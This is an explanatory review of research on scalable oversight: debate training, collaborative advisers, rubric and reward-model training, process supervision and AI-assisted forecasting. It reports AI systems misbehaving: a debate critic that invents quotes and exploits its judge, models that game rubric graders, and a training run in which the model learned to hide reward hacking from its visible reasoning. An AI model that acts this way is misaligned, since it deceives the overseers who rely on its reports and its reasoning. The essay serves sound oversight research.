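Bob's success depended on a limit on the length of his critiques. In early runs without one, his critiques grew longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. The successful runs limited him to between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. However, the word limit also keeps Bob from fully explaining some subtle mistakes, which take more than 150 words to explain.

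Even with the limit, Bob did not always debate honestly. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about ambiguous wording. With the weakened judge, he invented quotes and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Some of his instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but training led him to attack them anyway because he got more reward for it.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the same experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob's dishonesty matters less than it seems to, because developers keep only Alice's first answer after training and throw away the rest. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case possible whether or not the client is guilty. Alice then has an incentive to write solutions that survive even unfair attacks. One result supports this. When Kenton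 and colleagues told both players to mislead the weakened judge, Bob kept inventing errors and the judge became less reliable, but Alice still learned to solve the problems about as well as she did with honest instructions.

This makes using debate in training different from using it as Carro's and Rahman's participants did. A person considering surgery would read the debate, and a Bob who had learned to invent quotes would be dangerous to rely on. Good results for Alice therefore do not show that people would benefit from listening to the trained debaters.

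Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who used a similar design on easier mathematics problems. Wells's solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the easier problems explain the difference. The model that Wells's team trained could already solve most of them, so the team had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. This explanation is plausible but remains a guess, because the two projects also used different models and training methods. In both projects, a critic that was free to pursue a win found weaknesses in the judge.

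### Advisers who try to agree

If rewarding people or models for winning creates these problems, it may be better to have them look for the truth together. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tried this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In each round, both models tried to identify the crux, the specific point on which their disagreement depended, and then each decided whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five rounds. A weaker model then read the exchange and chose an answer.

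Averaged over two pairs of advisers and two judges, accuracy was 62.1% when advisers could change their answers. It was 49.2% when the same advisers debated without being allowed to change them, which is about as good as picking one of the two advisers at random. Judges scored 57.0% after reading five rounds of independent argument from each adviser, and 19.6% without any help.

Trusting the stronger adviser every time would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly better than the collaborative method. A real judge might not know which adviser was stronger, but the discussion did not produce more right answers than the better adviser gave alone. The collaborative method's lead over debate also varied, from 21.3 percentage points with one pair to 4.3 with the other. With the second pair, two independent advisers did better than either method.

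The advisers came to agree on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge accepted their shared answer in almost every case. On about a third of the questions, the advisers had agreed on the wrong answer, so the judge accepted it without hearing anyone still defend the right one. In a debate, the judge would at least have heard the case against the wrong answer.

Jiang and colleagues did not train the models to use the method, and they assume that both advisers follow their instructions and reason honestly. An adviser pushing for a particular answer could exploit the other's tendency to compromise. The benefit of collaboration also depended on the judge. With one pair of advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3 percentage points better with collaboration than with debate, but stronger judges did about three points worse. Stronger judges may learn more from seeing both sides of an argument, while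 weaker ones may do better when the advisers settle it for them.

### Without a known answer

Carro and colleagues explain that subjects people hold strong views on often have no agreed answer. A debate on such a subject might change many people's minds without showing that anyone's judgment had improved.

The results apply most directly to the factual parts of an open-ended question. Someone considering laser eye surgery could use a debate to decide which of two claims about complication rates is right, and would be less likely to fall for a misleading adviser. But human judges in these studies were right roughly 60% to 70% of the time, which is too low for decisions that depend on several facts. Someone who judges each of four facts correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, will get all four right only 24% of the time. They would do better to look up the facts where they can.

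The experiments also made the choice easier by offering one right answer and one wrong one. In the surgery case, neither debater has to be right. One might have the better facts while the other better understands what the patient cares about. Choosing the winner would then be a poor way to decide, even if the debate were fair.

Developers would also find it harder to tell whether debate was working. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the critic is better than the judge, but this check requires problems with known answers. A developer could run it on mathematics and hope the critic is also better than the judge at evaluating medical advice. Kenton and colleagues could tell their word limits worked because they could measure Alice's accuracy. A developer without known answers would notice if Bob won every debate, but might not notice both players slowly learning to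 mislead the judge.

Some of the useful behaviour could still carry over to research plans. A plan may contain a hidden assumption that a critic can point out for a judge to examine, just as a critic can supply an input that makes a program fail. Elasky and colleagues think debate could help in this way, but their experiments did not test it. Experts may disagree about whether a hidden assumption is serious enough to reject the plan, whereas a program's failure on a given input is easy to confirm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes this kind of difficulty, and Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound reasoning from merely plausible argument in such cases.

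Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on open-ended tasks by training with small models and using a much stronger model's verdicts in place of known answers. This would show whether debate brings a weak judge's verdicts closer to the stronger model's, but it would miss mistakes that the stronger model shares with the debaters. It would also count a patient's choice as wrong whenever the stronger model would have weighed the halos differently.

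## Can models be trained on questions that have no answer key?

Debate is one of several ways to reward a model when nobody can supply the right answer. Developers can also use a reward model or a rubric, both of which produce a score that reinforcement learning can raise. Models can therefore be trained on open-ended questions, but it is harder to tell whether a higher score means a better answer.

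### Three ways to compute a reward

The simplest reward needs an answer key. If x is a question, y is the model's response and a(x) is the known answer, the verifiable reward is

$$r_{\text{ver}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer in } y \text{ matches } a(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A response to "What is 17 × 24?" scores 1 if it ends with 408 and 0 otherwise, however good the working is.

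A reward model replaces the key with a prediction, learned from people's past choices, of which response they would prefer, as it did for the book summaries. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores without drifting too far from the version they started with. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write the goal as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

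Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The KL term measures drift as the average log ratio of each response's probability under the model in training to its probability under the original. A response that has become ten times as probable contributes the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, to that average. If β is 0.1, the penalty for that response is 0.23, so its score must be at least that much higher to make up for it. The penalty matters because the reward model was trained on a limited set of responses, and its scores become less reliable for responses unlike those.

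A rubric splits the judgment into separate criteria. For each criterion k, a grader, usually another language model, sets $g_k$ to 1 if the description fits the response and to 0 if it doesn't. Each criterion has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for a merit and negative for a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

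$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

This is the weighted share of criteria that the response satisfies, where avoiding a fault counts as satisfying a criterion.

Suppose someone who drives at night for a living asks whether to have laser eye surgery. The table shows how two answers score on a small rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | Long answer | Short answer |
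|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions halos around lights | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Compares the long-term costs of surgery and glasses | 2 | Yes | No |
| Explains that eyes can drift back towards short-sightedness | 2 | Yes | No |
| Recommends an examination by a surgeon | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a false complication rate | −1 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **0.9** | **0.6** |

The long answer covers every topic on the list, but it invents a complication rate and recommends surgery without considering the person's job. It loses one point out of ten. The short answer explains that halos would be a serious problem for a night driver and advises keeping the glasses unless an examination finds that the risk is low. This is better advice for this person, but it scores 0.6 because it leaves out costs and drift. The rubric's author could add a criterion about night driving, but would have to work out in advance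 what matters to this person, which is much of what makes the question open-ended.

### Does practice on closed tasks carry over?

If training on mathematics also made models better at open-ended questions, developers could avoid these problems by using only questions with answer keys. Yin and colleagues tested how far such gains carry over. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 prompts from one source: competition mathematics, web questions with known answers (mostly about science and technology), or open-ended chat. They rewarded responses either by checking the final answer or with a reward model that never saw the answer key. The training method was otherwise the same, with no penalty for drift (β = 0).

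MATH500 and AIME are sets of competition math problems, and AIME is much harder. HumanEval tests programming. AlpacaEval 2 tests replies to everyday requests. A language model compares each reply with one from another model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
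| None (original model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Answer key | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The model trained on chat, without an answer key, solved only three fewer of the 500 MATH500 problems than the model trained on mathematics, and did about twice as well in conversation. Training on mathematics improved the conversation score from 4.3 to 29.9. Adding more checkable questions would probably not close the gap, because an earlier model trained on 46 times as many web questions, also with a check on the final answer, scored only 30.3.

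After training on just 1,000 chat prompts, the model scored 76.4 on MATH500, while its conversation score kept rising with more prompts. This suggests that a little training of almost any kind brings out mathematical ability the original model already had. Chat might not be able to replace mathematics in a much longer training run, and mathematics prompts already gave better results on the harder AIME problems. Training on mathematics first and then on chat gave the best MATH500 score, 83.2, but the conversation score was 48.8 instead of 61.2.

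The results are encouraging for open-ended training, but conversation benchmarks are a weak stand-in for hard open-ended questions. The judge is a language model that chooses between two replies. It can compare how clear the replies are and how helpful they sound, but it cannot check how a decision turns out or whether the advice suits the person asking. The reward model and the judge may also favor the same features, so training on the reward model's scores could raise the judge's scores without improving the advice.

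Yin and colleagues checked for some of these problems. On a second conversation benchmark, the chat-trained model kept its lead when the scoring discounted length and formatting. Regrading AlpacaEval 2 with a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, left the models in the same order but lowered the chat-trained model's score from 61.2 to 21.9 and the mathematics-trained model's from 29.9 to 8.9. The ranking therefore seems fairly reliable, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. Neither check included questions that would be hard for the judge.

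### When the grader makes mistakes

Rubrics should make grading more reliable, because it is easier to decide whether an answer mentions halos than whether it is good. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately models make such decisions. They collected 2,458 pairs of a criterion and a piece of AI work, and had people decide whether the work met the criterion. They measured the models' balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on met and unmet criteria, so guessing scores 50%.

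The best model scored 94.7 on research reports, and people scored 94.5. On records of coding agents at work, which were about seven times as long, the best model scored 89.4 and people scored 90.5. The best models apply clear criteria about as well as people do. But Peng and colleagues had first removed about 6% of the criteria from their sources as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including those that depended on personal preference. Such criteria would be common in a rubric for an open-ended question.

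As in debate, training can magnify a judge's small error rate by rewarding answers that the judge wrongly favours. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on thousands of medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The graders were GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Throughout training, a panel of three leading models from different companies also graded the responses with the same rubrics, but its scores did not affect the reward.

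With the weaker grader, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly credited by the grader that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Some of the rejected credits were probably random grading errors, but the steady rise with the weaker grader suggests that the model was learning which grading errors earned reward.

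In about a third of the mistakes, a criterion required two things and the grader accepted an answer that gave only one. For example, the criterion might require both how often halos occur and how long they last, when the answer gave only how often. In other cases, the grader credited the text with a claim it didn't make, or accepted an answer because it was on the right topic. The weaker grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same.

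### When the rubric leaves something out

Better graders do not fix a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from the original model and the model trained on medical questions under the stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

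The panel also rated specific qualities on a seven-point scale. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The responses were much longer after training and contained more claims, including more false ones.

The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and less than 9% went to criteria for being correct or avoiding faults. During training, the share of the first kind that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. People can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it might mislead. The long answer about laser surgery scores well for the same reason.

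The preference for the original model came from language models too, so it does not prove that doctors or patients would agree. The panel had agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but that test did not cover overall quality. The preference appeared in all four main training runs. It was weakest in science with the stronger grader, where the trained model still won only 37.6% of comparisons.

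Benchmarks that use rubrics may not detect the problem. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the same medical model kept improving until the end of training. HealthBench puts more of its weight, about 22%, on avoiding faults, but most of its weight still rewards what an answer includes.

### Making rubrics harder to exploit

One proposed remedy is to keep changing the rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria each time they computed a reward. Suppose a model learns that opening every answer with a list of bullet points satisfies the criterion "well organised". This trick always raises the score under a fixed rubric, but works less reliably if the criterion is missing half the time. An answer that is better in many ways still scores well on the remaining criteria.

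Yang and colleagues trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and tracked their quality with a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs twenty times as much. Without dropout, the scores from Sonnet rose and then fell, while those from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. Dropout reduced the decline and, late in training, raised the average score from Sonnet by up to 3 percentage points on a difficult medical benchmark and up to 7 on questions about research.

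Dropout helped most on the research questions, but even there the model fell from a peak of 69.8% to a later average of 57.4%. Without dropout, it fell from 67.5% to 50.4%. Either model would have been much better if training had stopped at its peak. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so small differences could be due to chance. A rubric also can't penalise a fault that nobody wrote into it, however often it changes.

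Another approach makes some criteria compulsory. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a response that fails an essential criterion gets no reward, whatever else it does well. Where possible, a model only extracts a value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct value. The model can't see the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. If not stating false complication rates were an essential criterion in the laser surgery rubric, the long answer would score 0 and the short one would keep its 0.6.

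Yu and colleagues tested this on questions about images, such as what a chart shows or how many objects are present. Average scores on 15 benchmarks were 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than when only the final answer was checked. These questions have right answers, so the result supports using finer checks where some checking is possible. Someone grading the advice about surgery would still need to know that the complication rate was false.

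A developer with no answer key also needs a way to detect when training has gone wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that requires no outside grader. They had the model write responses while it could see the rubric, then compared how likely it was to write those same responses with and without the rubric. As training succeeds, the difference shrinks, because the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weaker grader, the difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, so a developer can use the signal to decide roughly when to stop training. But the signal measures progress towards following the rubric, so a developer can't use it to detect that the rubric is incomplete.

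Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead had an AI agent search the training records for signs of reward hacking. They planted biases in the grader, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves, so that they would know when the hacking began. In six training runs, models learned to exploit the bias. The agent could see the prompts, responses, rubrics and scores but not the planted bias, and it compared responses from early and late in training. It detected the hacking in all six runs, and its best version's estimate of when the hacking began was off by an average of 20 training steps. Two simpler monitors, which did not compare different stages of training, each missed the hacking in three runs.

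Self-praise and pet phrases are easy to notice once someone compares early and late responses. A gradual loss of accuracy in medical advice would be harder to spot, particularly for a monitor that does not know the right advice. The agent also only reported the problem, and the developer still had to decide how to fix the reward.

### Rewarding the steps instead of the result

All of these methods score a finished answer. In 2022 Ought argued for process supervision, which rewards or checks the steps of reasoning, over outcome supervision, which rewards only the result. People already trust some results because of the process that produced them. Before the James Webb Space Telescope had ever been used, engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists cannot look up the age of a stone tool, so they infer it from the age of the sediment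 around it.

Ought gave two reasons for building AI systems with process supervision. The first was that it could work where outcomes arrive too late to learn from. The outcomes of some forecasts arrive soon enough to train on, but those of thirty-year forecasts and most policy or career decisions do not. The second was that it gives systems no outcome score to exploit. Ought expected that it would eventually be easier for powerful systems to corrupt a measure than to achieve what it was meant to measure.

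Ought sketched a process for deciding whether to take iron supplements. The system would first clarify which benefits the person hopes for, then search for studies, discard those with unsuitable participants or a high risk of bias, and combine the rest. This is a form of factored cognition in which developers would train each step separately, using human examples or feedback on that step. An adviser on business decisions could work similarly. It would learn to make decisions that a well-informed supervisor approves of in advance, rather than learning from which decisions later made money.

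The main difficulty is that outcome training usually works better on whatever it measures. A developer who has built a system from separate steps can nearly always improve its overall score by training all the steps together. After that, a step labelled "discard biased studies" may do something else that raises the score, and nobody can check that step separately. Ought acknowledged that systems trained as a whole had already replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing.

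Ought hoped that one part of a process-based system might review proposed changes and reject any that made another part harder to understand, even if they improved the results. Readers doubted that developers would keep such a rule once it reduced performance. One reader suggested that a more promising commercial reason for separate parts is that developers can reuse a part in many products and share the cost of training it.

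Other readers questioned whether a visible process is safer. A system with thousands of steps may be harder to predict than one trained towards a known goal in a known setting. If so, people's limited time might be better spent on defining the goal. Prescribed steps could also confine a model to methods that people already know.

Ought's second reason has another weakness. A person's approval of a step is also a score, so a model can learn to write steps that look sound whether or not they are. Like decomposition, process supervision helps only if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole. That is plausible for "Did this trial include people who drive at night?" and less so for "How much should halos count against surgery?"

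### What happened to visible reasoning

Since 2022 outcome training has again advanced faster. Developers have trained reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, largely on results, even though these models might look like the kind of system Ought wanted. Yin and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with automatic checks as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so a chain of thought that reaches the right answer by a bad argument gets the same reward as one with a good argument.

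The written reasoning can still be useful to people. A model's chain of thought sometimes contains an explicit plan to cheat on a programming task, for instance by writing code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem. Developers who find such a passage may be tempted to penalise it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examined a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the model's visible reasoning had affected its reward. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

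Suppose the model began with 1,000 hacks and the number grew by 26%, to 1,260. The number not mentioned in its reasoning would rise from 112 to about 459. Someone reading only the reasoning would see admitted hacks fall from 888 to about 801, even though hacking had increased. The actual numbers may differ, because suspicious features in a solution are only an indirect measure of hacking.

In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the reward, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's conclusion that the model stopped mentioning hacking because of the pressure on its reasoning. The quoted figures do not establish that this pressure also caused the extra hacking, since hacking can increase during training anyway.

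This did not test the system Ought proposed, which would have no overall score to reward shortcuts. Here the model could still gain reward by taking shortcuts, so training encouraged it to keep taking them without mentioning them. The result still shows that combining the two methods carelessly is dangerous. If a model earns one reward for a persuasive recommendation about eye surgery and another for reasoning that looks careful, it may learn to write careful-looking reasons for a recommendation it reached in some other way.

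## Do people reason better with machine help?

Forecasting is a good way to test whether machines help people reason. Forecasters weigh incomplete evidence, as people do with open-ended questions, but they eventually learn whether they were right. Ought built a software library for forecasters but stopped developing it after concluding that many forecasts depend more on good research and reasoning than on such software.

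The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities they gave and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates next month. If it does, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it doesn't, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

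Forecasters do best under this measure by reporting what they believe. If the true chance of a cut is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% gives a worse expected score of 0.25, the same as always saying 50%.

### Forecasting with an assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 991 people. In November 2023 they forecast six numbers for the end of the year, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. One group could consult a GPT-4-Turbo model instructed to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. A second group had the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave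 no forecasts.

The answers were numbers, so the trial measured how far each forecast was from the truth. The table shows the average errors on a common scale.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Good advice | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Deliberately poor advice | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The good assistant reduced error by 24% and the poor one by 28%, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. One question, about the computing power behind Bitcoin, strongly affected this result. Without it, the reductions were 41% and 29%, though Schoenegger and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the data.

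The poor assistant may have helped by giving people a rough idea of the size of the answer. Its forecast of the number of commercial flights in operation was 46% too high, yet its users had an average error of 0.03 on that question, compared with 0.39 in the control group. Someone who doesn't know whether the answer is in the thousands or the millions can gain a lot from a biased estimate. The trial therefore shows that people answered more accurately, but not that they reasoned better.

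How people use an assistant may matter more than how good it is. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study in which teams of three discussed questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Each person then made their own forecast. Some teams could use one of four language models, and Ming later sorted the people in those teams into three groups by how they had worked with the model. The Brier scores here are multiplied by 100.

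| Forecasters | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 35 | 14.7 |
| Adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

Averaged over all three groups, people with a model scored about 13.6, only slightly better than people without one and much worse than the models alone. The nine people who used a model to confirm a guess did worse than they would have by always answering 50%. These groups are tiny, and Ming does not describe the assignment of teams as random. The people who reasoned back and forth with a model also scored about four standard deviations higher than other users on intellectual humility. That gap is far larger than psychologists usually find, which is a reason to wait for the larger study Ming is planning.

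### Models against expert forecasters

By 2026 models could forecast about as well as experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's continuing test. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions.

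In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison. It pointed out that the superforecasters of 2024 had mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also suspected that models were copying market prices, because the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) found that, after correcting for the number of comparisons, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the prices they were given. The superforecasters had not beaten them either.

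Tournaments that collect new human forecasts avoid the problem of an old baseline. In spring 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of leading AI systems with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The AI team scored 1.25 points below the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025, it had been 20 points behind. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, so much of the AI team's strength came from combining forecasts.

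In September, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the Cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. It also says that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* judged that specialised systems equalled or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT were about six months behind.

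Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, explains part of this success. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, but a model can do a week of the forecaster's research in half an hour. The forecaster also asks how much human supervision such systems still need.

### Training on what happened next

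Most of these systems combine general models with tools for finding evidence. Developers can also train models on past forecasting questions. A model's knowledge stops at a certain date, so developers can ask it to predict later events whose outcomes they already know, and use those outcomes as rewards.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) turned about 250,000 news articles into 52,000 questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. More than 40% of the questions selected at one stage contained clues to their answers, so a second model rewrote or removed them. After training, a small model forecast about as well as much larger commercial ones. Rewarding only correct answers made its stated probabilities less reliable. Rewarding it by Brier score alone discouraged it from exploring answers to hard questions, so the final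 reward combined the two. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) had also trained a small model to forecast about as well as leading ones, using questions from a prediction market.

Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes training an open model on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models it was compared with. Giving every event an 18.8% chance, the rate at which such events had happened in an earlier tournament, would have scored 22.3, so knowing only that most such events don't happen could earn nearly half of the final score.

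In those projects, researchers or other software gathered the evidence beforehand. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for evidence as well as forecast, by having it forecast the same event on several dates before the result. For questions with several possible answers, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome across all the answers. On one test, the model's score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, where spreading the probability evenly would have scored 0.771. The answer it rated most likely was right on 50.5% of questions, up from 41.6%.

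Ye and colleagues also found that a common training technique can undermine the score's incentive to be honest. The technique compares several attempts at one question and divides their rewards by how much those rewards vary. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and the rewards vary twice as much when it happens as when it doesn't. Training then gives half as much weight to the cases where it happens, which pushes the model towards forecasting 33%. Leaving out the division removes this distortion.

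A model can't be trained on outcomes that haven't happened yet. To score a thirty-year forecast today, a developer would need a model trained only on data more than thirty years old. Astral Codex Ten describes this as the ideal test. Good results on questions that resolve within months may not carry over to questions about climate policy or career choice.

Decisions also require predictions about options that people end up not choosing. A person considering laser eye surgery wants to know how well they would see in twelve years with the operation and without it, but they will experience only one of these outcomes. Astral Codex Ten reports that, about a year earlier, models were significantly worse at questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Researchers are now testing models on a strategy game, where they can return to a saved position, change one decision and see what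 difference it makes. Forecasters also have an unusually poor record on AI itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the mathematical Millennium Problems that year.

### Can non-experts match experts?

When researchers can't wait for an outcome, they can use an expert's answer as the standard. In a "sandwiching" test, a non-expert uses a model to do a task they could not do alone, and researchers compare the result with an expert's, so the model sits between the two people. According to *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the model is capable enough to do the task but may not do what the non-expert wants. For the surgery question, researchers might test whether patients using a model judge the medical evidence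 as well as an eye surgeon does.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment on this question, using exam questions from many subjects and reading questions under a time limit. People who could chat with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone and than people working without it. This was an encouraging start because they had no special procedure for checking the model's claims.

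It has been harder to improve on simply consulting a model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested several ways of helping people judge a model's answers in subjects where they were unlikely to know anything the model didn't. Across two studies, none worked better overall than consulting the model alone. In the second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The paper also reanalysed earlier, more optimistic results and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the models of the time did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

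People can still improve accuracy where a model is unsure. In experiments on checking facts in AI-written text, *Human–AI Complementarity* (2025) found that the model was more accurate than people when its confidence was high, but less accurate when its confidence was low. Using the model's verdict in the first case and a person's in the second can therefore be more accurate than using either alone. This depends on how well the model's confidence predicts its accuracy, which researchers can confirm only on questions with known answers.

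Sandwiching works only while some experts do the task better than the model. It is also limited by what those experts can judge. A surgeon's answer is a reasonable standard for how often complications occur, but not for how much a particular patient should mind them.

### Critiques of other people's work

A model can also help by pointing out possible flaws and leaving the verdict to a person. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries. The models' critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead readers. The study also found signs that the models could detect flaws that they did not mention.

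In 2024 McAleese and colleagues did similar work on computer code. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), their critic models caught more bugs than people working without help. When the code contained errors that a model had made naturally, reviewers preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics found errors in training data that people had rated flawless, but they also invented bugs. People working with a critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic did alone.

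A critic's false warnings can outnumber its correct ones even when it is fairly accurate. Suppose 10 out of 100 programs contain a bug, and a critic flags nine of them along with 18 of the 90 sound programs. Only a third of its 27 warnings are correct. A programmer can test each warning by running the code, but someone reading a critique of medical advice may have no comparable test and could reject good advice.

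*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) extended critiques to the design of experiments. It used language models to simulate the participants in planned behavioural studies, then generated critiques of the designs. These critiques received an average rating of 2.44 for importance and validity, compared with 1.53 for critiques by people. Critiques that a model wrote without a simulation received 2.31, so the simulations added little to the rating. Four of the paper's authors gave the ratings and may have favoured their own system. Better critiques also don't necessarily lead to better experiments.

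### Saving time

In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up some stages of research, later stages such as testing and checking become the bottleneck.

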